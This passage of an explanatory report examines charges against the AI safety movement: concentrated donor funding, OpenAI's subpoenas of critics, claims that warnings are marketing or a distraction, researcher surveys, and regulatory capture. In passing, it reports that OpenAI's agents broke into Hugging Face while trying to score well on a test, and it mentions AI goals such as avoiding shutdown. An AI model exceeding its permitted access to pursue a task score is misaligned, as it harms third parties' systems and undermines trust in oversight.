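The reader should not go below 10% in either case. Tracing a report's funding can show that it adds little evidence, but the report may still be right. Separate funding doesn't guarantee independence either, since ten authors with ten funders may all have relied on the same flawed paper. The calculation also treats each report as a bare opinion. If a report describes an experiment that others can repeat, readers can judge it by the experiment, whoever paid for it.

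A donor can produce this kind of agreement without telling anyone what to write, by hiring people who already worry about extinction and paying for work on extinction rather than other problems. Evidence that donors select people and topics this way is therefore a good reason to give the agreement less weight, but it isn't evidence that anyone gave orders.

### Horizon's fellows in Congress

In October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. It reported that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created the year before. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who led work on AI legislation, each had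 a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal's fellow had come directly from OpenAI.

American law allows nonprofits to pay for such fellows, and other organisations also do. But Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has an interest. Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, invested in Anthropic in 2021. He promised to put any returns into philanthropy, and Open Philanthropy's spokesman called the suggestion of a financial motive "misguided."

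Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that the institute did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct them to particular offices. Politico found an August 2022 Open Philanthropy document that said the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. It also said that the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview.

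The fellows' salaries and placements are documented, as is some selection of like-minded people. Politico inferred the fellows' influence on legislation from their positions and from Open Philanthropy's statement that they would help draft bills. It did not identify any provision that a fellow had written for a donor's benefit. Heinrich's office said senior staff supervised his fellow, and Young's office said his fellow had little to do with AI policy.

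The most direct lobbying described in the article was by Jeff Alstott, a researcher at RAND. In April 2023 he circulated a plan to require licences for advanced AI, said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff, and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. That month, RAND received $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy for AI research. RAND said the grant had no bearing on its recommendations and that Alstott wanted secrecy because the plan wasn't final. The timing is equally consistent with a donor buying advocacy and with a donor choosing an institution whose staff already shared the donor's views.

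Retellings often made stronger claims than the original story. Lazzaro (2023) told Fortune's readers that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington," although Politico had found many of the placements on Horizon's own website. Horizon was less open about its money, and Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked how much still came from Open Philanthropy. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later reported that Moskovitz's other nonprofit, Good Ventures, had given Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. It counted nine fellows in Republican offices and six in Democratic ones, and noted that some had published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI, so any selection for alarm was far from perfect.

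### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI suspected a different donor, Elon Musk, who was fighting in court to stop the company from restructuring as a for-profit business. Several nonprofits opposed the same plan. At least seven of OpenAI's critics received subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over documents, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025).

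In early August 2025, OpenAI served separate subpoenas on Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin (Krietzberg, *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*, 2025). According to Calvin, whose account thezvi reproduces in *OpenAI #15*, a sheriff's deputy came to his door as he and his wife sat down to dinner. OpenAI wanted documents about any role Musk had played in founding Encode and any communications with him or with Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Calvin said no such documents existed. The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (2025) reports that one subpoena also demanded everything Encode had on SB 53, a California AI safety bill that OpenAI had fought and Encode had helped draft.

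Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that Encode had inserted itself into the lawsuit by filing a brief. He said the company wanted to know who funded Encode and how it was involved, and that a subpoena was a routine way to find out. The Decoder reports that he also described the subpoenas as part of preserving evidence. According to another Decoder report, Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, accused the groups of continuing to "duck, dodge, bob, and weave" when asked about their funders. Calvin replied that Musk did not fund Encode and was not behind SB 53, and that OpenAI was using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics.

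Kwon had a reasonable case for asking about the brief. But the brief and a shared objection to OpenAI's plans did not show that Musk had paid for anything, and his role remained a guess. The demand about SB 53 is harder to defend, because a state bill has no obvious connection to who was behind a brief in Musk's lawsuit. People can also oppose the same company without sharing a donor. One of the recipients was the San Francisco Foundation, whose complaint concerned OpenAI's charitable assets.

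Encode does share a donor with other safety groups, but it is Tallinn, not Musk. The newsletter amuseonx, which is hostile to the movement, reports in *Follow the Power* that Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund lists a recommended grant of $516,000 to Encode for 2025.

### Anthropic's investors and the groups they fund

Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. Their philanthropies also support groups that warn about AI. This double role drew national attention in September 2026, first through Bass's post and then through the Washington Examiner. Crozier (2026) reported there, in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, that allies of Anthropic backed organisations that issued such warnings. An "ally" in this dispute may be an investor, a former colleague or a relative by marriage, and readers can easily mistake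 any of them for the company.

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays reporters to work in newsrooms, is a well-documented example. *Who Paid the Journalists Who Demanded Jensen Huang Resign?* (amuseonx) cites grant records showing that Coefficient Giving has awarded it $23.1 million since 2023. Tarbell has 24 fellows, runs a newsletter called Transformer, and counts "catalyzing policy change" as a measure of a grant's success. It refuses money from frontier developers but not from people who own shares in them. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026, in Semafor) reported that Tarbell announced $10 million for AI coverage in October 2026. Tarbell therefore helps decide how much AI reporting there is and who does it.

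Critics also pointed to the resignation of Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, after newspapers reported his relationship with a businesswoman and her alleged links to Chinese intelligence. On 9 November 2026 Transformer's editor called on him to resign, and the next day four Tarbell fellows published articles about the matter in four different outlets. The amuseonx newsletter called this a campaign, but acknowledged that The New York Times had broken the story on 29 October without any Tarbell reporters. Technology journalists also have reason to cover a scandal at Nvidia without being told to.

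Transformer could reasonably have told readers that its main funder's founder had a stake in Anthropic, which opposed Nvidia over chip exports to China. Freedom Bunker's partisan article *Follow The Money* (2026) points out that the call for Huang's resignation carried no funding note. It also reports that The Wall Street Journal later retreated from key parts of its spy reporting, and that Nvidia reinstated Huang. The Journal found the weakness in its reporting by rechecking the evidence, and a list of Tarbell's donors would not have revealed it.

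Bass's claims about METR are less well supported. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeated them without checking. Bass wrote that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll," but METR says it takes no funding from AI companies, although they give it free use of their models for testing. The $7 billion figure is also close to an upper limit, because Forbes estimated the donated shares at no more than 0.8% of Anthropic.

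A more modest concern about funding remains. Redwood Research, which worked with METR to investigate the escape of OpenAI's agents, has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, points out that much of the money expected for such work depends on Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public. Even if nobody asked them for a favour, the people who check AI companies would then have a stake in those companies' market value.

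Safety groups have criticized Anthropic despite that stake, which suggests it doesn't control what they say. The Center for AI Safety received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022. On 18 November 2026, just before Anthropic's shares went on sale, it published *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* and signed a statement accusing Anthropic of racing to build the AI it warns about. SaferAI, a group that rates AI companies and whose main funder is Tallinn, has issued three downgrades. In *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, itbb accepts that these ratings don't look friendly but argues that SaferAI should publish its conflicts of interest anyway. The demand is sound, because outsiders can't tell what an evaluator chose not to examine.

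### The Stanford Review's investigation

In October 2026 The Stanford Review claimed to have evidence of a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a slowdown. It connected four events that followed one another between July and September: the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, METR and Redwood's investigation, Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and an essay by Dario Amodei.

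Many of the links are real. Page Hedley, who leads one of the two nonprofits that supported the letter, used to be a director at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the investigation, used to work at Coefficient Giving. Other links are trivial, such as accounts on the effective altruists' forum. The article also reports that Redwood's founder once dated Caroline Ellison, who went to prison over FTX, but that relationship has no bearing on what OpenAI's agents did. The article points to no error in the investigation. OpenAI and Hugging Face had themselves disclosed the break-in a month before METR and Redwood published.

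The evidence of planning is stronger for Coxon's resignation. The Wall Street Journal published its interview with him 18 minutes before he announced his departure on X, where professional advocates were among the first to repost him. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, adds that a communications firm had been seeking interviews for him. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) described a well-orchestrated media strategy but thought Coxon's fears were heartfelt. Somebody clearly prepared the publicity, as people commonly do for a book or a whistleblower.

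The Stanford Review infers from this that one network arranged the whole sequence. But no safety group made OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face. People who had long wanted a slowdown could each have seized on the incident without a common plan. Even amuseonx, a critic of the movement, concedes that "no document shows Tallinn directing a post."

Ji (2026) drew a similar inference in *The AI Bill Bernie Sanders Introduced Was Drafted in London*, which originally claimed that ControlAI, a campaign group that Tallinn funds, had drafted two national bans on superintelligent AI. According to a November correction, ControlAI wrote the British bill and only consulted on Senator Sanders's.

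### The money on both sides

Estimates of AI safety funding depend on what they include. Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine* gives the largest. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a New York Post passage that divides the total into $37.8 billion in pledges and $5.9 billion spent, and criticizes the newspaper's use of the figures. The project counts $3.9 billion in grants from Coefficient Giving, but that funder, then called Open Philanthropy, spent only about $46 million on AI safety in 2023. Most of the $43 billion therefore has little to do with warnings about AI. Weiss-Blatt's estimate of $1 billion is more accurate, but it covers technical research as well as advocacy.

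The industry also pays for political influence. The political group Leading the Future opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development" and is spending millions on at least 48 congressional races, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). Its donors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, as well as OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, who gave in a personal capacity.

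| Recipient | Donor | Amount | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders | $50 million | Reuters |
| Leading the Future | Greg and Anna Brockman | $25 million | Reuters |
| Public First Action | Anthropic | at least $40 million | Reuters |
| METR | several | $71 million pledged in six months | Protos |
| Redwood Research | Coefficient Giving | $36 million | Stan |
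| Tarbell Center | Coefficient Giving | $23.1 million since 2023 | amuseonx |

Leading the Future received $75 million from one couple, one firm and the firm's founders, so it too depends on a few donors. Its main opponent, Public First Action, opposes a federal law that would override state AI rules. Public First Action's largest known contribution came from Anthropic. Much of the election money on both sides therefore comes from AI companies, their executives and their investors. Philanthropy matters far more in research and journalism. The table leaves out what the companies spend on their own lobbyists, advertising and researchers, so it understates the industry's spending.

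Both sides also pay to shape opinion. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that ControlAI sponsored an episode of the science channel SciShow that drew 1.8 million views. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that effective altruists were involved in starting Humans First, a campaign that now uses Trump supporters as its messengers, and that some of the president's allies suspect it of hiding rich donors behind a grassroots front. Sacks himself backs Innovation Council Action, which planned to score politicians on their support for Trump's AI agenda, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

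### Official inquiries

Bass called for a congressional investigation, but by late November 2026 no congressional, tax or legal inquiry into the funding of AI safety nonprofits had become public. The amuseonx newsletter complained that nobody in Congress was investigating the people who had demanded Huang's resignation, and said many of them were on Tarbell's payroll.

The nearest comparison is a House committee's inquiry into three left-wing nonprofits with links to Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman in Shanghai. *House Panel Warns Singham-Linked Nonprofits Of Possible Depositions Over Subpoenas* (Zhang, 2026) reports that in October the committee threatened to question their staff under oath about alleged Chinese influence. The tax authorities have also opened at least four criminal investigations in a crackdown on groups that the administration accuses of funding political violence.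 An internal memo describing the investigations covers March to July and names no targets, according to *Internal Memo Reveals What Trump’s IRS Has Been Doing To Left-Wing Groups* (Freedom Bunker, 2026).

Democrats won Congress on 3 November and take over its committees in January (IBTimes UK, *Democrats Probe Whether Nvidia's $26M in Contributions to Trump's Projects Influenced Approval*). They have shown more interest in AI companies than in safety donors, and in October twenty House Democrats pressed OpenAI to protect whistleblowers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). A congressional inquiry into the donors is therefore less likely than before the election, though federal agencies could still open one.

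### The four questions

The critics are right that a few donors pay for much of the field and choose people and topics that fit their concerns. Someone also prepared the publicity for Coxon's resignation. But the critics have not shown that Musk was behind Encode or that one network planned the events of summer 2026.

Public distrust of AI has causes other than the donors Sacks blames. Fortune (2026) argues that Coxon's warning spread so widely because a public backlash, including opposition to data centres, already existed. There was no such backlash when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton quit Google with a similar warning in May 2023. The donors were already spending tens of millions of dollars a year then, so their money alone can't explain the difference.

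The Stanford Review draws blame away from OpenAI when it treats the attack on Hugging Face mainly as an opportunity that effective altruists exploited. OpenAI's agents carried out the attack, but the article focuses on who funded the investigators and leaves the company's own failures in the background.

*Does the accuser blame the whole group for one person's act?* Charts of the network encourage this kind of blame because they show a grant, a marriage and an old forum account as the same kind of link. Such a chart would place the Center for AI Safety among Anthropic's allies.

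Critics are right to discount agreement among people who share a funder and to ask for fuller disclosure, and doing so isn't scapegoating. But Sacks scapegoats donors when he claims that the distrust is manufactured, to the extent that he blames them for distrust the AI companies earned themselves.

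## The charge that warnings are marketing and a distraction

Critics on the left and the right also argue that warnings about AI help the AI companies, regardless of who funds them. Their argument combines a marketing claim, that talk of extinction sells AI by making it seem powerful, with a distraction claim, that the same talk draws attention away from harms AI already causes. Either claim could be true without the other. A university researcher's warning might distract people from those harms without selling anything, while a company's boast about a dangerous product might win customers and leave public debate unchanged.

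### Extinction as a sales pitch

The claim that warnings are marketing starts from the cost of AI. OpenAI and Anthropic were spending cash quickly and preparing to sell shares to the public when warnings of extinction multiplied in September 2026. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that such valuable companies need to appear to sell the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing could seem more powerful than a technology that might end history. He adds that a machine able to wipe out civilisation would surely be able to do routine office work.

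Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) calls such warnings "criti-hype," a word that Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype." Its writer, Richard Seymour, thinks the warnings credit the software with powers it lacks. He argues that a language model is a fixed function with no more goals of its own than a thermostat. In his view, researchers speak of its goals because doing so predicts its behaviour well, but then slip into treating those goals as causes that could produce further goals, such as avoiding being switched off. Seymour may be right about the word "goal," but the practical worry doesn't depend on it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while trying to do well on a test, and the damage was the same whether or not they had goals in his sense.

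In Prospect, the science writer Philip Ball blames journalists as well as companies. He argues that Silicon Valley has promoted a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, so interviewers are awed by their predictions. He sees little difference between enthusiasts and "doomers," because both proclaim the technology's power. Ball quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who objects to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle" and wants many other kinds of experts to be heard.

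Other critics focus on the beliefs that AI developers share with the people who warn about AI. Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?* finds it bizarre that an industry should call its product essential, inevitable and possibly fatal to everyone. It groups rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists as the "REL nexus," and notes that they are common both in the companies and among those raising the alarm. In 2024, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres had already grouped these movements with several others under the acronym TESCREAL, and argued that the language of safety helps AI developers avoid accountability.

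On the American right, David Sacks accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to shape regulation. PJ Media's *Welcome to the Age of Psyops* (2026) lists five ways in which "doomerism" serves the men it calls AI oligarchs, the first being that it promotes their technology. Some people in the AI business agree. *The psychology of AI doom*, in a newsletter from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that a few entrepreneurs have used the supposed dangers to attract investors, reasoning that anything able to destroy the world must be very valuable.

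These critics disagree about whether the warnings are part of a deliberate plan. PJ Media suspects a coordinated campaign. Seymour doesn't doubt that the researchers who warn are sincere, Ball thinks the companies have come to believe their own myth, and Serazio says the warnings help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to. Disproving a coordinated campaign would therefore answer PJ Media but not the other three.

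### Warnings that predate the companies

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), Scott Alexander, a blogger well known among rationalists, replies in detail to the idea that the warnings are a corporate plot. He points out that the heads of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had anything to sell.

His main example is Dario Amodei. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when Amodei had no job in technology, he debated the danger of superintelligent AI with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. A 62-page record of the debate survives. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, Amodei told the podcast 80,000 Hours that he and Paul Christiano were the company's entire safety team. He was already worried that competing laboratories would neglect safety in an arms race.

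That year Amodei hired Page Hedley to advise OpenAI on policy. Hedley, who later led one of the nonprofits behind *Pacing the Frontier*, proposed a coalition of laboratories that would coordinate with an international body. In a New Yorker article that Alexander quotes, Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" Brockman evidently did not see the warning as a way to make money.

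This history shows that Amodei did not invent his fear to sell Anthropic's products, though the fear could still have been useful to the companies. Jacobin notes that the danger of AI was part of the case for founding OpenAI in 2015 as a rival to DeepMind, and that Elon Musk, an early investor, used to say AI "could render humanity extinct." So the fear gave people a reason to back a new AI laboratory years before OpenAI had a chatbot to sell.

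### What researchers outside the companies think

If the warnings were mostly marketing, people with nothing to sell should be much less worried. The best evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In December 2024 it began its fourth survey by emailing 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published in 2023 at five leading conferences or in one journal. It received 2,052 replies, about 10%, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the results came out only in September 2026.

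The researchers estimated the chance that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the average was 18.3%. AI Impacts asked three versions of the question and got answers from 1,489 people in all. Of these, 51% put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. Alexander adds that 72% of those surveyed wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

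The survey does not establish Alexander's conclusion that experts outside the big companies are "just as concerned" as those inside. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%. The survey's general question had no deadline and also included outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose power, so a researcher who answered 10% was making a much milder claim than Hubinger.

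Alexander's examples of individual researchers are also mixed. He writes that neither Geoffrey Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google until he resigned in 2023 to speak freely. The third pioneer he mentions, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and isn't worried. If fear were the obvious way to sell AI, LeCun would have a good reason to spread it.

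The percentages are also rough. Most of the people AI Impacts invited did not respond, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to take part. Wording strongly affected another forecast. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but a 50% chance that every occupation could be automated only by 2098. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the previous survey, while AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the method. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* dismisses all such percentages as guesswork.

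The marketing claim is about why people are afraid, not whether they are right, so it can be wrong even if every estimate is a guess. The survey probably included too few people from frontier developers, which now publish less at those conferences. This weakness helps here, because it means most respondents had no such company to promote.

Ball's argument suggests that independent researchers may instead have absorbed the industry's story like everyone else. But a 2016 AI Impacts survey, conducted six years before ChatGPT, found a median estimate of 5% for the chance of outcomes such as extinction if AI reached human level (cited in Hoes and Gilardi, 2025, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*). Ball himself traces the fear to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking, neither of whom sold AI.

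Concern among researchers has remained widespread. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop frontier development. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) quotes Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to found a nonprofit, as saying in September 2026 that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term."

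### What a warning costs a company

Big Technology argues that the warnings of September 2026 were terrible marketing. Politicians responded by calling for hearings and for pauses in building data centres, just when OpenAI and Anthropic needed rapid growth to justify their valuations. thezvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* cites polls that were also discouraging for the companies, with nearly eight in ten Americans in favour of slowing or stopping AI development and 64% of voters thinking it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival.

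thezvi says AI companies discourage their staff from talking about this fear, through cultural pressure and sometimes by withholding permission, especially at Anthropic. Companies that wanted to spread the fear would presumably encourage such talk. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, the nonprofit Palisade Research published interviews with 12 current and former employees of three leading developers, but only one had worked at Anthropic, and he had already left. TechCentral.ie quotes Jacob Coxon as saying that executives who sound measured in the press admit their fear in private. Yet Hubinger and fellow researcher Samuel Marks publicly supported Coxon while still working at Anthropic, and Jacobin infers that Hubinger's statement had official approval.

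In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) argues that industry insiders and political groups have promoted the claim that safety concerns are a "psyop," perhaps one run for Big Tech. If he is right, some people in the AI business expect the warnings to hurt them. But a company known for caution could still benefit from a scare that damages its rivals.

Companies that ask for a slowdown may also be giving up less than it seems. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* points out that they face bottlenecks in financing and building data centres, so a slower pace might suit them. TechCentral.ie compares their appeals for oversight with their other activities, noting that shortly before Coxon resigned, Sam Altman and Musk took part in a gathering of G20 technology ministers where the US government urged a hands-off approach to regulation.

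The effect of a warning probably depends on who hears it. The same sentence could persuade an investor that a company has valuable technology and persuade a senator to restrict it. Critics who call the warnings a sales pitch are thinking mainly of customers and investors, while Big Technology focuses on the political reaction.

### Warnings that came with products

The marketing claim is strongest where a warning accompanied a product. The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* gives two examples. In 2019 OpenAI said its language model GPT-2 was too dangerous for general release. It later released the model, and the main result was greater curiosity about OpenAI's work. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Mythos could find previously unknown flaws in operating systems and browsers. It limited access to a few companies, including Apple and Amazon,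 and publicised the decision with what the newspaper called a "slick video."

Both announcements described what a particular model could do, not the risk of extinction, so they served as product descriptions as well as warnings. If a bank reads that a model finds flaws nobody else has found, it learns that both criminals and its own security team might want the model. The newspaper accepts that Anthropic's evidence was "unsettling." If the claim was true, the public needed to hear it, even though it also advertised Mythos.

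The same article mentions Amodei's prediction in January 2026 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. An employer could easily read this as a promise of lower wage bills, while talk of extinction gives customers no comparably specific reason to buy. The newspaper wrote in April that such talk had gone out of fashion among executives. When it returned in September, the most prominent warning came from a researcher who had just quit.

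### How a warning can be both sincere and useful

Coxon insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt." Serazio replied that a warning can be alarming and true and still work as an advertisement. Both can be right, because Coxon was describing his motives and Serazio the warning's effect.

Companies can benefit from sincere fear of AI without planning to. Jacobin explains that people can believe a technology might kill everyone and still build it because they think less careful people will build it if they don't. Someone who accepts this reasoning can sincerely use the same argument to warn about AI, recruit staff and ask for investment. A company also chooses which of its employees' fears to publicise, and it has little commercial reason to hold back those that make its product look powerful. The published warnings may therefore all be sincere even if the selection favours the company.

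According to SMARTmania, Mary Phuong, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told Palisade Research that people should be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her. Her candour doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Outsiders can't inspect her motives or an executive's, but they can see what people give up. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) reports that Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on more powerful language models in March 2023, but that none of them observed it. Daniel Kokotajlo, by contrast, put about $2 million of OpenAI shares at risk in 2024 when he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company.

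People who resign may gain something too. Big Technology points to book deals, podcast appearances and jobs with campaign groups, though it adds that these rewards don't invalidate the warnings. Professors who study alignment also have careers to advance, and many depend on the donors described in the previous section. Those interests could lead them to exaggerate. But most of them have no AI model to sell or share price to protect, so the marketing charge applies much less to them than to Anthropic or OpenAI.

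### Attention to present harms

The distraction claim, unlike the marketing claim, could apply to anyone who talks about extinction, even those with nothing to sell. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna stated it in the title of a 2023 article for Scientific American, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 Nature editorial that called narratives about existential risk fearmongering and asked for serious discussion of "actual risks." According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee also found apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, though it did not rule out catastrophe.

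The harms these critics want people to discuss are serious. Ball lists misinformation, stolen creative work, data centres' demand for energy, lost jobs and the companies' growing power. He quotes Jack Stilgoe, a science policy expert at University College London, who fears that if governments regulate "a future fantasy" they will "lose sight of where the real power lies." *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) argues that constant attention to the end of the world has made present problems worse. Marcus has no quarrel with Coxon personally, and defended him against false claims about his career.

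### Testing the claim on newspaper readers

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about extinction makes people worry less about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read about present harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of The New York Times, so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Each participant then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, or how serious they would be.

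The table shows how much higher or lower average ratings were among people who had read about extinction than in the control group. A dash means Hoes and Gilardi did not report that comparison for the study.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–10) | – | – | +0.31 |
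| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Seriousness of present harms (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

*Statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

The headlines about extinction made readers think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, and in the first study they slightly increased it. In the third study, people in every group still thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

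One result supports the critics. In the second study, people who had read about extinction expected present harms to be 0.42 points less serious on a ten-point scale. The result narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction, and it disappeared in the larger third study. A rough calculation from the third study's reported figures suggests that a true fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely.

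The experiments have limits. Participants read a few headlines once, which is very different from months of television coverage. They came from a paid online panel and took part more than two years before the alarm of September 2026. More importantly, they could rate extinction and biased hiring software as equally serious without having to choose between them, while editors have limited space and legislatures have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, and leaves open whether talk of extinction diverts funding, expertise or regulators' attention.

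But total attention to AI can grow. According to figures from the pollster David Shor, reproduced by thezvi, the importance voters attached to AI rose as much in one week of September 2026 as in the whole year before. In the same figures, 80% of voters thought AI was at least somewhat likely to cause widespread job losses within ten years. The warning about extinction may have brought more attention to the debate about jobs, although a poll can't show whether it did.

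### Testing the claim on governments

Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues that the distraction worked on governments. He writes that an American government document from 2016 and a European Commission document from 2021 did not mention societal collapse among the risks of AI. In March 2023, when politicians were discussing discrimination and deepfakes and the EU was negotiating its AI Act, executives began to warn about the loss of civilisation. That September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the words of an open letter that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed. Moments later she praised the voluntary rules AI companies had drawn up in the United States. A few months later, according to Kayser-Bril, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

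He contrasts this with the tobacco industry. In 1953 cigarette executives decided to respond to evidence of harm by asking for more research, and many industries have since copied them. He argues that AI companies instead talk about future dangers, which makes present dangers look small and makes the companies look like the only ones able to control what they created. He thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked than that they agreed on it in secret.

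The sequence is suggestive, but ChatGPT was also released in the middle of it, in late 2022. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out the distraction argument and examines whether talk of extinction caused each effect that critics attribute to it. It finds a simpler explanation for the investment, which is that ChatGPT's success attracted money and the rapid development that followed made people more afraid. It also notes that extra investment would not necessarily stop anyone from dealing with present harms. The companies also don't seem to use extinction as a cover, since OpenAI's agreements with departing staff restricted criticism of every kind, including talk about extinction.

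The paper partly agrees with the critics. It accepts that executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could well distract from present harms. Kayser-Bril describes something similar in Brussels, where the companies had a financial reason to prefer voluntary rules and von der Leyen had the power to propose binding ones.

Researchers who study loss of control helped make the subject respectable, and some of them campaigned for governments to prioritize it. They share responsibility for what officials chose to discuss. But people can ask for work on extinction risk without asking for weaker rules on deepfakes, and many of these researchers had no part in the negotiations over the AI Act. Blaming the whole field for a weaker law would shift responsibility from the companies that wanted it and the officials who agreed to it.

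## The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry, or some of its firms, shape rules for their own benefit. Unlike critics who make the distraction claim, which assumes that AI companies want to avoid binding rules, other critics say that leading developers support safety laws because such laws would hurt smaller competitors more. They also say that safety advocates help these developers, whether they mean to or not.

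### Where the theory comes from

The Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation instead of cash from the government because new firms would enter to claim a share of any subsidy, while a rule that keeps new firms out protects the existing ones. He proposed that every industry with enough political power will try to control entry. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

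Stigler also tested the idea on truck regulation. In the early 1930s every American state limited the size and weight of trucks, and railways, which were losing short-distance freight to them, had an interest in strict limits. Stigler found that states allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where the roads were good, and where railways mostly carried freight over long distances and so had less to fear. Concern for the roads can't explain why Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

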